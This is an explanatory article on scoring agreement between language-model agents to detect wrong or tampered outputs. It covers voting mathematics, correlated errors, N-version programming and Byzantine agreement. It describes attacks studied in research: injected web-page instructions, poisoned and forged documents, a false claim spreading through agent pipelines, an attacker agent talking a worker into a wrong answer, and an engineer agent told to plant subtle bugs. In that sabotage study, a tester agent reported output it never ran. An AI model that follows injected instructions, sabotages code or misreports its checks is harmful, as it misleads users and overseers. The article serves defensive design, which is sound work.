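# Agreement between AI agents as a check on unreliable or tampered outputs

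## What an agreement score is and what it guards against

An agreement score measures how closely one AI agent's output matches the outputs of other agents given the same task. A low score is a warning that the output may be wrong or may have been tampered with. Engineers were already using this idea by the 1980s, when systems on an airliner and a railway compared the outputs of two separately written programs and treated a mismatch as a fault. The comparison is easy to make with language models because getting a second or fifth output takes only a few more calls to a model.

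### Agents, pipelines and two kinds of bad output

An agent here is a language model with a role, instructions and often tools, such as a search engine or an email account, whose output another component uses. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), a study of how one agent can talk another out of a correct answer, calls this a "role-bound model instance". One model can fill several such roles. In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) count participants by whether each is separately addressable and can affect the others, even if all of them run on the same model. "Five agents" can therefore mean five different models or one model used five times, and the difference matters a good deal to how far their agreement can be trusted.

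In a multi-agent pipeline, agents pass outputs to one another until they produce a final answer or action. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues built a fairly typical one with ten agents in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026). An orchestrator receives the task and a planner splits it up. Two researchers, an analyst and a coder do the work, a reviewer and a critic check it, and a summarizer and a validator prepare the final answer. Each output is called a generation, whether it is an answer, a piece of code, a message or a proposed action. Most agents accept their inputs without checking them, so a bad generation near the start can affect the final answer or action.

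A bad generation may be unreliable or compromised. An unreliable generation is wrong through ordinary model error. Bappy and colleagues found a clear case among 147 recorded runs on standard benchmarks: after its first search failed, an agent gave "diamond" as the compound it was looking for, retrieved nothing to support this, and skipped the other five steps of its plan. A compromised generation is one that an attacker has shaped through injected instructions, poisoned data or a tampered model. For example, a research agent may fetch a web page that contains an instruction to drop its current task and adopt a new objective. The model receives the page's text and the operator's instructions in one stream, with nothing to distinguish them, so it may follow the instruction on the page.

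Ordinary errors and tampering can look the same to the next agent in line, because both can produce a fluent, confident, wrong answer. An agreement score does not distinguish them, and it does not need to if the aim is only to stop bad output. But the two spread differently across a group of agents. Ordinary errors occur where the task is hard, while an attacker picks the wrong answer in advance and can try to plant it in several agents at once.

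### Three rates for judging a check

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's aim, but evaluations differ in what they count as an attempt and as the aim. Of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited, 13 calculated an attack success rate, over such different events that the rates cannot be compared. What counts as a success can vary even within one paper. Bappy and colleagues count an injected web page as a success once its content passes at least two handoffs without being flagged, and a hijacked plan as a success once compliance with the plan drops below one half. They call injection the most effective of their four attacks, at 61% to 72%, although their figures for the other three range from 76% to 86%.

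Utility is how well the system does its ordinary task, with and without attacks. It must be measured separately because an agent can finish the user's job and carry out the attacker's instruction in the same run, which is why *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of injected instructions, scores the two separately. A system can also resist attacks but do its ordinary task badly. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models in small teams of agents on 300 attacks and 100 harmless tasks. In teams that took turns in a fixed order, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had the best safety score of the ten, 54 out of 100, and the worst score on harmless tasks, 17. Those models are now old, but a system that withholds everything still has an attack success rate of zero.

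The false alarm rate is the share of good generations that the check flags. It means little without the share of bad generations that the check catches. In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), one system raised an alarm only when a set of fixed rules and a language model both flagged a message. Its false alarm rate was 0.6%, but it caught just 19.8% of the attacks.

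### Five agents and a yes/no question

The correct answer isn't available at run time, so other agents' answers have to serve as a substitute. There are two reasons to think this can work. First, agents that work separately share a reason to reach the right answer, but on an open question they can go wrong in many different ways, so their errors tend to differ. Second, an attacker who has compromised one agent has not necessarily compromised the others.

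A yes/no question is a hard case for this reasoning, because there is only one way to be wrong and any two mistaken agents will agree. Take five agents, each right 80% of the time, whose errors are independent. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are right:

10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.942

So the group is right 94.2% of the time, against 80% for any one member. If an attacker controls one agent and makes it always give the attacker's wrong answer, three of the four honest agents must be right to outvote it. The group is then right 4(0.8)³(0.2) + (0.8)⁴ = 81.9% of the time, which is hardly better than asking one honest agent. With two compromised agents, all three honest ones must be right, which happens (0.8)³ = 51.2% of the time. With three compromised agents, the majority is never right.

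The same count can serve as an alarm instead of a vote. Give each answer a score equal to the share of the other four agents that match it, and flag the answer if no more than one of them does. Under the same assumptions the results are:

| Compromised agents (of five) | Majority is right | Attacker's answers flagged | Sound answers flagged (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% | none to flag | 2.7% |
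| 1 | 81.9% | 81.9% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 51.2% | 51.2% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The two middle columns match because an answer shared by at most one other agent is a minority answer, so the check flags the same answers that a majority vote rejects. In the last column, as more agents are compromised, fewer remain to agree with each honest answer. Once the attacker controls three of the five agents, the check flags every honest answer, which helps the attacker.

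This calculation rests on two assumptions. The first is that honest agents err independently. If all five failed on the same questions, the majority would be right only 80% of the time, and the agents would be unanimous when wrong, so readers would get no warning from the score. Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Studies of both human-written and machine-written programs have found correlated errors, which occur together more often than chance would predict. Yang and colleagues point out that a shared model, prompt or poisoned source can produce agreement without collusion, and that such agreement is not independent support.

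The other assumption is that honest agents outnumber compromised ones. This is necessary here but not sufficient. With two compromised agents, the honest agents still have three votes to two, but they win only about half the time. If each honest agent were right 99% of the time, they would win 97% of the time. How many agents an attacker controls depends on the method of attack. Tampering with three separately hosted models takes three break-ins, but a single poisoned document that all five agents read may be enough to compromise all of them.

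### From program versions to sampled answers

Both assumptions, and the disputes about them, are older than language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, all versions run on each input, and the majority output wins. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the method to 1978, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) credits it to Chen and Avizienis. Some engineers used the comparison only as an alarm. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs ran on separate processors and the system disconnected itself if their outputs kept differing by more than a set threshold. On the Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement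 between two programs turned the signals red. Both systems could respond this way because each had a safe state to fall back on. Backup procedures could land the aircraft, and the trains could safely stop.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment ran 27 independently written programs through a million tests and rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently. They concluded that N-version programming might improve reliability less than the theory predicted. The method remained mostly a tool for safety-critical systems, in part because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Coding agents have lowered that cost, and Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48 machine-written versions. Their failures were not independent either, but voting still helped. A single version failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, while a majority vote of three failed on an average of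 131. Almost all of the improvement came from avoiding the very high failure counts of the worst versions. More than half of the single versions had no failures, but the worst failed on 10,469 inputs, compared with 419 for the worst group of three.

N-version programming deals with honest mistakes. Theory began to address malice with Byzantine agreement, which is named after *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. In the paper, generals around a besieged city must agree on one plan by messenger, and some of them may be traitors who send conflicting messages. With spoken messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreement only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal. For N participants of whom B are faulty, this means N ≥ 3B + 1, so five agents can tolerate one traitor, but seven agents cannot be sure of tolerating three, even though the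 other four are honest. A simple majority is not enough because a traitor may tell each colleague something different and no trusted party collects the votes. The problem is easier in a pipeline where one trusted component reads every agent's answer directly.

Language-model agents have so far been bad at reaching agreement. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of 4, 8 or 16 small Qwen3 models had to agree on a number, and none had a stake in which number they chose. Larger groups agreed less often even when no agent was malicious, and a single malicious agent was enough to collapse consensus. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) also reports failures well within the conditions where the classical bound guarantees success. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) attributes the problem to classical theory's assumption that behaviour is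 deterministic and verifiable. This assumption matters most for honest agents, because the theory already allows malicious agents to behave arbitrarily, and a language model can depart from the protocol without meaning harm. Newer designs drop the rigid protocol but still treat neighbouring agents as potentially unreliable. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), each agent solves the problem itself, compares its reasoning with a neighbour's answer and scores that answer between 0 and 1, ignoring the neighbour's stated confidence.

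A separate line of work asks one model the same question many times. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning from a single model and keeps the most common final answer. Later studies, including one on code generation that Ron and colleagues cite, found that samples from different models solve more problems than samples from one. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales published in 2023, uses repeated sampling to flag statements the model may have made up. It draws several further answers and compares each sentence of the original answer with them, on the reasoning that a model tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it has made up.

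SelfCheckGPT looked for made-up content and did not consider attackers. Similar checks have since appeared as defences against attacks. *PVDetector* (2026) describes one as a baseline for its own method. This baseline rewords the user's input several ways, collects the model's response to each version, and reports an attack if the average divergence between responses exceeds a threshold. Resampling one model fails as a defence if an injected instruction survives every rewording or the model itself has been corrupted, because the samples will then agree on the attacker's answer.

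### What a designer has to decide

The designer of such a check must first choose the agents, whose agreement is informative only to the extent that their errors differ. The designer must then decide whether to compare them before or after they read one another's work, and whether to do so at every handoff or only at the final answer. A late comparison may come after an agent has already taken an action, such as sending an email. Agreement is easy to score for yes/no answers but much harder for free text, code or a sequence of actions, where two sound outputs may share almost no words.

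An agreement score affects the output only once someone sets a threshold below which the system abstains, either by withholding the answer or by passing it to a person. Raising the threshold stops more bad generations but also more good ones, which reduces utility. The designer must also assume that an attacker knows about the check and will try to imitate the honest agents or outnumber them. A pipeline may resist attacks because of its models or other filters rather than the score. Finding out requires an ablation, in which the designer switches off the score, leaves everything else in place, and repeats the same attacks to see how much the attack success rate rises.

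## Choosing agents whose agreement carries information

Suppose an agent reads a supplier's web page and reports that a part can withstand 120°C. A designer who wants a second opinion can run the same model again, give it a different prompt or role, ask a different model, or have an agent answer from a different source. In every case, the two answers still share some possible causes of error, and errors with a shared cause tend to make the answers agree.

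| Second opinion from | Errors and attacks it can expose | What the agents still share |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, sampled again | Slips and invented details that vary between runs; an injected instruction that works only some of the time | The model's misconceptions, the prompt, the documents, any tampering with the model |
| The same model with a new prompt or role | Mistakes that depend on the wording of a prompt; an instruction aimed at one role | The model's misconceptions, the documents, any tampering with the model |
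| A different model | One model's peculiar mistakes; a tampered model; an injected instruction that only some models follow | Misconceptions common to many models, an ambiguous task, the documents |
| Different source data | A false, outdated or poisoned document; an instruction hidden in one page | The model's own errors, if the model is the same; a mistake that one source copied from another |

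A designer can combine these methods, for example by giving two different models separate sources. All of them work less well if the agents read one another's messages before answering, because one agent can then pass its mistake to the rest.

### How many votes five agents are worth

A standard formula converts a group of agents that err together into an equivalent number of independent ones. If r is the average correlation between the errors of two agents, then n agents have

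n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

effective votes. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, credits the formula to Kish (1965). It comes from comparing variances. If each agent is right with probability p, the share of agents that are right has variance p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. For m independent agents the variance is p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula. Five agents with r = 0.5 have 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7 effective votes.

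| Agents | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

The total can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.5, going from five agents to 25 adds only a quarter of a vote.

This is a variance approximation, and it does not determine how often a majority will be right. For example, suppose two groups of five agents answer yes/no questions. In both groups each agent is right 80% of the time and r is 0.25, so both have 2.5 effective votes. In the copying group, all five agents share one answer on a random quarter of the questions, and that answer is right 80% of the time. On the other questions they err independently. In the hard-question group, every agent gets the easy half of the questions right, and on the other half each agent is right 60% of the time, independently of the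 others.

The majority is right 90.7% of the time in the copying group and 84.1% in the hard-question group. But the copying group is unanimously wrong on 5.0% of questions, compared with 0.5% for the hard-question group. A designer who uses disagreement as an alarm should care more about unanimous errors than about majority accuracy, because disagreement can't reveal them.

With a very large number of agents, the majority in the hard-question group is almost always right, while the majority's accuracy in the copying group levels off at 95%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, a majority converges on the truth as long as shared causes never push the agents' accuracy below one half. If they can, some error remains however many agents vote. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives this remaining error for a model in which a hidden common factor drives the errors.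 For agents that are right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 between the agents' hidden variables leaves the majority wrong about 12% of the time. Shared error can also change how many matching votes a designer should require, according to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which fitted a model of shared error to votes from 28 language models.

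### The precedent of independently written programs

The best-known precedent for these shared errors is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, which found that separately written programs do not fail independently. Students at two universities, working without communicating, each wrote a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the main trial. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reported that the programs were individually very reliable, but that a few kinds of fault, mostly in geometric calculations, accounted for most of the joint failures. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply accusing them of inaccurate statements.

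When Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents, at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The main cause was again a geometric error. The task includes deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger.

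Changing the coding agent did not prevent this. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 34 of the 52 pairs from the same coding agent failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents. Some other failures came from the specification, which was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. Every program started from that specification, so using a different model could not have removed the ambiguity.

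### Asking the same model again

The easiest way to get more votes is to sample the same model again. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues, 2026) tested this by taking a majority vote among 1 to 25 agents, each a fresh sample from the same model. The experiments used six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and four sets of mathematics questions. Some questions were clean, and others contained random punctuation or misspellings, including real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. Average accuracy across all conditions rose from 65.8% with one agent to 72.7% with five, 75.5% with ten and 77.4% with 25. More than half of the improvement came from the first four extra agents.

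Adding agents did not shrink the loss from noise. The Wikipedia misspellings lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points with one agent, 8.6 with five and 8.7 with ten, and the gap stayed at about 8 points up to 25 agents. In the paper's averages, the heaviest punctuation noise lowered accuracy by 3.6 points with one agent and 4.2 with five or ten, which contradicts its claim that five to ten agents largely neutralize punctuation noise. Voting raised accuracy by similar amounts on clean and noisy questions, enough that five agents on heavily punctuated questions did better than one agent on clean questions.

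One of the paper's examples shows why another sample may not help. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes four into muffins and sells the rest at $2 each, which earns her $18. The misspellings garbled the sentence about the muffins, and the model counted those four eggs as sold and answered $26. A second sample would come from the same garbled sentence. Alavi and colleagues suggest that noise leads the samples to repeat the same mistakes, although they did not measure the correlation. They also did not test an attacker who adapts to the model's outputs.

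Resampling suppresses unreliable attacks but makes reliable ones slightly more reliable. Suppose five samples read a page with an injected instruction, and each decides independently whether to follow it. If the instruction works on 30% of samples, most of the five follow it 16% of the time. If it works on 90% of samples, most of the five follow it 99% of the time.

### Changing the prompt or role

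There is only weak evidence that giving each agent its own instructions makes their errors differ. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems. They used a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that asked for an unconventional solution. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, they should both fail about F₁F₂/T of them. On ordinary inputs, the overlap was on average 2.04 standard deviations above that figure. This excess was only 0.03 lower for pairs written under different prompts than for pairs written under the same prompt, but 0.36 lower for pairs from different models than for pairs from the same model.

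*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports a similarly negative result in competition mathematics. It assigned voters different strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, to make their errors less correlated, and concluded that this did not work. Both studies used tasks with one correct result and no attacker. Giving an agent a different role may help more against an injected instruction addressed to, say, "the coder", but neither study tested that.

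### Using a different model

Varying the model helps more than varying the prompt. When Nogueira and colleagues combined five programs from a mix of models, majority voting achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when all five programs came from one model. The single-model groups were still more reliable overall, at 94% against 91%, probably because more of them used the strongest models and diversity does not make up for weak members.

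These figures may understate what an agreement check could catch, because two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs, and the check would detect the difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the errors a check would miss. It reports how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Across 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

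Sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6 on HuggingFace. Accuracy had a larger effect. Kim and colleagues estimate that two Helm models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two average models. Some of this increase could come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would agree on correct answers that the key marks wrong.

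Models sold under different brand names also may not make errors independently. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. They adjusted for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy, for example, are both right on 81% of questions. Their measure is

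(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance.

They also found that a model acting as a judge favours models whose mistakes resemble its own. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. A judge from another company can have the same bias if its errors are similar to those of the model it is judging.

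Nogueira and colleagues, by contrast, found that their stronger models had more distinctive failures than their weaker ones. The studies use different tasks and different definitions of a shared error, so they do not settle whether stronger models will give better second opinions. Most of the models in the 2025 studies are also much less capable than current ones.

Other 2026 studies still find large correlations. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of different models correlated at 0.591, so thirty answers were worth only 1.65 effective votes. Models of the same family were not detectably more correlated than models of different families, so mixing families would not have helped much. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every panel of three from its five best judge models. The best panel was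 right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, which cost a third as much.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, and the paper concludes that consensus cannot improve reliability here. That is a fair conclusion about voting, but disagreement could still serve as a warning. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so some model had the right answer on about nine in ten of the questions that the vote got wrong. A check that required unanimity would have flagged those questions. It would also have flagged every question that only one model got wrong, which could mean many false alarms.

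### Using different source data

A separate source can expose a poisoned document that would otherwise mislead every agent, provided the source is not a copy of that document. The PACT defence therefore counts separate origins of evidence instead of agents.

Agents can share a source in less obvious ways. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had two agents turn the eligibility rules of clinical trials into code in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier can prove that a program meets a specification. The Specifier agent defined who is eligible, the Implementer agent wrote a program to decide eligibility, and the verifier checked whether the program always matched the definition. In an early version, both agents worked from the same list of facts extracted from the trial document, and their results matched for 50 of 52 documents. But a mistake in the list would have gone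 into both agents' work, so the matches were not evidence that the list was right.

Maji then had each agent read the original text. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the agents agreed on 54 of the 91 documents that could be compared, or 59.3%. One agent was told to read literally and the other to infer the intended meaning, so a change of prompt can produce disagreement. There were no human-checked answers, so it is unknown whether the disagreement marked errors.

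When the weaker GPT-4.1-nano took the Implementer's role, agreement fell to 13 of 91 documents (14.3%). One of those agreements was spurious. The Implementer had found no numerical limits in the text, and its program called the Specifier's definition and returned the result. The verifier accepted this because a definition always matches itself. Excluding this case leaves 12 documents (13.2%).

The shortcut appeared in only one case, in one of the four model pairings, which is too little to show how common it is. The audit could have missed subtler copying, because it searched only for a direct call to the definition. But the design flaw is easy to reproduce, because an agent that can call, import or look up another agent's answer can agree with it without doing the task. Each agent should receive the task and the raw material separately, with access to as little of the other agents' output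 as the comparison allows.

### Model family, data source and number of agents

A second **model family** helps most when the designer is worried about a tampered model or the habits of a particular one. The measured reduction in ordinary shared errors is modest. The second family should be about as accurate as the first, because an unrelated agent that is right only 60% of the time will raise a false alarm on about 40% of sound answers. The number of agents from each family also matters. If three of five agents run on the same model, an attacker who tampers with that model controls the majority. *Hidden Clones* proposes voting within each family first and then across families, so that a large family of near-copies does not outvote the rest.

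A separate **data source** helps more than a different model when agents read web pages, emails or other material that an outsider can write, because a different model would still read the same poisoned page. Separate sources are harder to arrange, and they add false alarms because honest sources may differ when one is older or covers a slightly different case. When a task has only one proper source, such as a signed contract, each agent can at least read the original instead of relying on one agent's summary.

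Three to five is a reasonable **number of agents** to start with. Alavi and colleagues got most of their improvement by the fifth sample, and under the effective-votes formula, more agents add little unless r is low. Beyond that, money is usually better spent on another model or source than on more samples.

A designer can estimate r by running the candidate agents on questions with known answers, and should also count how often they give the same wrong answer. But r measured on ordinary questions will not predict what happens under attack, because the attack adds a new shared cause of error. The designer therefore has to repeat the test with a false document planted where the agents will read it.

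## Where in the pipeline to compare outputs

Agents stop giving independent answers once they read one another's work, even if they use different models and separate sources. A designer can compare their outputs before that happens, at each handoff, or just before the pipeline gives its final answer or takes an action.

| Position of the check | What it can catch | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
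| Before agents read one another's outputs | An error or attack that affects only some of the agents | An error that all the agents share; anything that goes wrong later | Several agents must do the same task |
| At each handoff | A bad output before other agents build on it | A false claim that the check has already accepted | More calls and more chances of a false alarm |
| Before the final answer or action | A problem that is visible in the final output, wherever it began | An error that every agent has adopted by then; harm from earlier actions | Redoing work that rested on an early error |

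### How reading changes agreement

Take a chain of three agents, a researcher, an analyst and a summarizer, that must find the highest temperature a part can withstand. Suppose each agent is right 80% of the time when working alone, and that two agents working separately never give the same wrong answer. The check flags the researcher's answer unless all three agree.

If the agents answer separately, they are unanimous only when all three are right, which happens (0.8)³ = 51.2% of the time. Comparing their answers therefore flags every wrong answer from the researcher.

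Now suppose the analyst reads the researcher's answer first, and the summarizer reads the analyst's. Each of them repeats what it has read 90% of the time and otherwise works out its own answer. All three are right with probability 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8)² = 76.8%. All three give the researcher's wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.9² = 16.2%. They are unanimous 93.0% of the time, and 17.4% of their unanimous answers are wrong, which is only slightly below the researcher's own error rate of 20%.

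| | Answers compared before reading | Answers compared after reading |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents agree | 51.2% | 93.0% |
| Unanimous answers that are wrong | 0% | 17.4% |
| Researcher's wrong answers flagged | 100% | 19% |
| Researcher's right answers flagged (false alarms) | 36% | 4% |

A designer who looked only at false alarms would choose the later comparison, although it misses four out of five errors. The 0% is a best case, because real agents share some errors even when they work separately. The agents can still discuss the question after the comparison, as long as the pipeline saves their first answers and calculates the score from those.

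### False consensus

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines false consensus as a state in which the share of agents that have adopted a false claim rises above a set threshold and stays there for several rounds. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or depends on it. For example, a coding agent may never mention a false claim about which software library to use but still write code that works only if the claim is true, so comparing the wording of outputs would not detect that the agent had adopted it.

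Xie and colleagues tested six widely used frameworks for building multi-agent systems by planting one false claim, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent adopted the claim, including in set-ups with a reviewer or quality-assurance role. Agents tend to trust their own instructions, so the first agent was likely to accept the claim. The experiment therefore measures how far an error spreads once one agent holds it, not how often such errors arise.

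To describe the spread, Xie and colleagues used a model from the study of contagion. An agent that does not yet hold the claim adopts it in the next round with probability

1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)

where the product runs over the agents whose output it reads, sⱼ is the probability that agent j holds the claim, and β is the chance that one such output passes it on. An agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ. The fitted β was 0.92 in a chain, 0.67 when a central agent exchanged messages with the others, and 0.37 when agents broadcast to the whole group. The fitted δ was never above 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the claim.

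The low β in the broadcast arrangement gives little protection, because an agent that reads five others holding the claim has about a 90% chance of adopting it (1 − 0.63⁵). An agreement score calculated at that point would count many matching outputs that all came from one planted notice.

The spread of a false claim also depended heavily on which agent it started in. In the two frameworks with a central agent, a false claim planted in that agent reached the whole system, while one planted in an outer agent had an infection rate of 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. If a designer can make only one early comparison, it should cover the agent whose output all the others read.

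Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections take more work. When they intervened at step 2, the pipeline had built up 1.0 rounds of contaminated work on average, compared with 3.9 at step 6. This count indicates how much work the agents may have to redo, but it rises with time almost by definition, so it is not evidence that late corrections fail more often.

Repeated discussion can increase hallucination even without a planted claim. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) had six agents discuss 1,317 factual questions over five rounds and reports that hallucination grew by a factor of 1.34. A defence that checked claims against outside sources, gave less weight to unreliable agents and isolated the worst of them reduced the hallucination rate from 0.118 to 0.072. Jamshidi warns that agents can converge on a false belief, so their agreement is an unreliable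 sign that they are right.

### Why later agents correct some errors and repeat others

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. The researchers ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics such as DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the original prompt and all the earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into separate claims and scored how poorly each claim was supported, using reference facts and a language model as judge. The hallucination score is the average, from 0 to 1, and lower is better. In the three-agent chains, it fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

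Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Following individual claims from one agent to the next helps to explain this:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The next agent repeated the error | 21.3% |
| The next agent weakened the error | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted it | 11.4% |
| The next agent made the error worse | 7.3% |
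| The next agent removed or distorted a true claim | 3.8% |
| The next agent changed its meaning in some other way | 1.6% |

Deleting a doubtful claim improves the hallucination score, but it can also remove a true statement.

Part of the fall may also come from which model went last. The reported averages match only if GPT-5.3 always went first in the main runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. For instance, LLaMA's overall score equals the final score of the three-agent chains. When Jamshidi and colleagues changed the order, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338. These scores are better than the 0.418 that GPT-5.3 scored as the first agent, so reading earlier answers probably did help, but they are clearly worse than 0.272.

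This result probably differs from Xie and colleagues' because of what the later agents could check against their own knowledge. A model can correct a mistake about photosynthesis that way, but its knowledge doesn't cover whether a company moved its data last month, so it has little reason to reject a plausible notice of the move.

Later agents can also correct an error that is visible in the work itself. In *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) built a chain of software agents and told the engineer agent to insert subtle bugs. With Qwen 3.5 27B in every role, the sabotage reduced the share of programming problems solved from 97.6% to 43.9%. This chain included a tester, but no agent acted on its report. When the researchers added a final agent that could change the code in response to the tester's report, the sabotaged chain solved 97.0%, 0.6 percentage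 points less than the same chain with an honest engineer. The fixer ran on the same model as the saboteur, so it was no more capable. But the tester and fixer could see both the problem and the code, so they could check whether the code solved the problem.

Among models with at least 9 billion parameters, this repair stage still let 19 sabotaged solutions through. In seven cases the tester approved the buggy code. One of these programs returned [0, 3] instead of [0, 1], but the tester, which had not run it, reported an output of [0, 1]. In 11 cases the tester reported a problem but the repaired code still failed. In the last case, the tester found the bug and recommended further checks until the code earned the status "NO_ISSUES". The pipeline searched the report for that phrase and, finding it, released the buggy code.

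The problems were short and self-contained, which makes correction easier. In Bappy and colleagues' ten-agent pipeline, which had a reviewer, a critic and a validator, the recovery rate after a successful attack never exceeded 22%, and was below 10% for injected instructions.

### Checking against evidence

A later agent can reliably correct an error only if it has something to test the error against. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* isolates this effect with a chain of an attacker, a worker and an aggregator. The worker reads a short fictional passage and answers a question about it, such as who designed a certain treaty. The attacker then tries to talk the worker into the wrong answer. The worker reports its conclusion to the aggregator, which sees neither the passage nor the attacker's messages.

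The experiment used five models as aggregators, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. When the worker was honest, the aggregators made no errors in 780 trials. When the attacker had access to the worker, they were wrong in 94.7% to 98.0% of trials, depending on the model. The aggregators repeated the false answer in 751 of the 757 trials where the worker accepted it. When they also received the source passage, they made no errors in 780 trials, even though the workers were just as corrupted.

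Both extreme results are partly due to the experiment's design. The facts were fictional, so an aggregator without the passage had no reason to doubt the worker. An aggregator with the passage had an easy reading task. The experiment shows that strong models repeat errors they cannot detect, but it doesn't establish that models given a long, ambiguous or forged source would do as well as those given this passage.

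A second experiment in the same work is closer to ordinary use. It planted five forged documents in a store of 35 files and left the genuine record in place. Each forgery was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had. When Claude Opus 5 searched the files itself, it noticed the problem in all 180 trials and gave the forged answer once. When it had to send the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 to read them, Opus gave the forged answer in 75 trials.

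Haiku's summary mentioned the forgery's missing provenance in only 96 of the 180 trials, so the handoff often removed the evidence that Opus would have used. Even when the summary included this warning, Opus gave the forged answer in 21 of those 96 trials. The designer should therefore let the checking agent open the original record instead of relying on a summary or quotation from the agent under test.

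Checking against a source can reject an answer that every agent gives, which comparing agents with each other cannot do, however many there are. It can also show that a single agent is right and the majority is wrong. In the temperature example, checking the manufacturer's data sheet would reveal the researcher's error even after the analyst and summarizer had copied it. The agent doing the check does not need to know how many others share the error or whether an attacker planted it.

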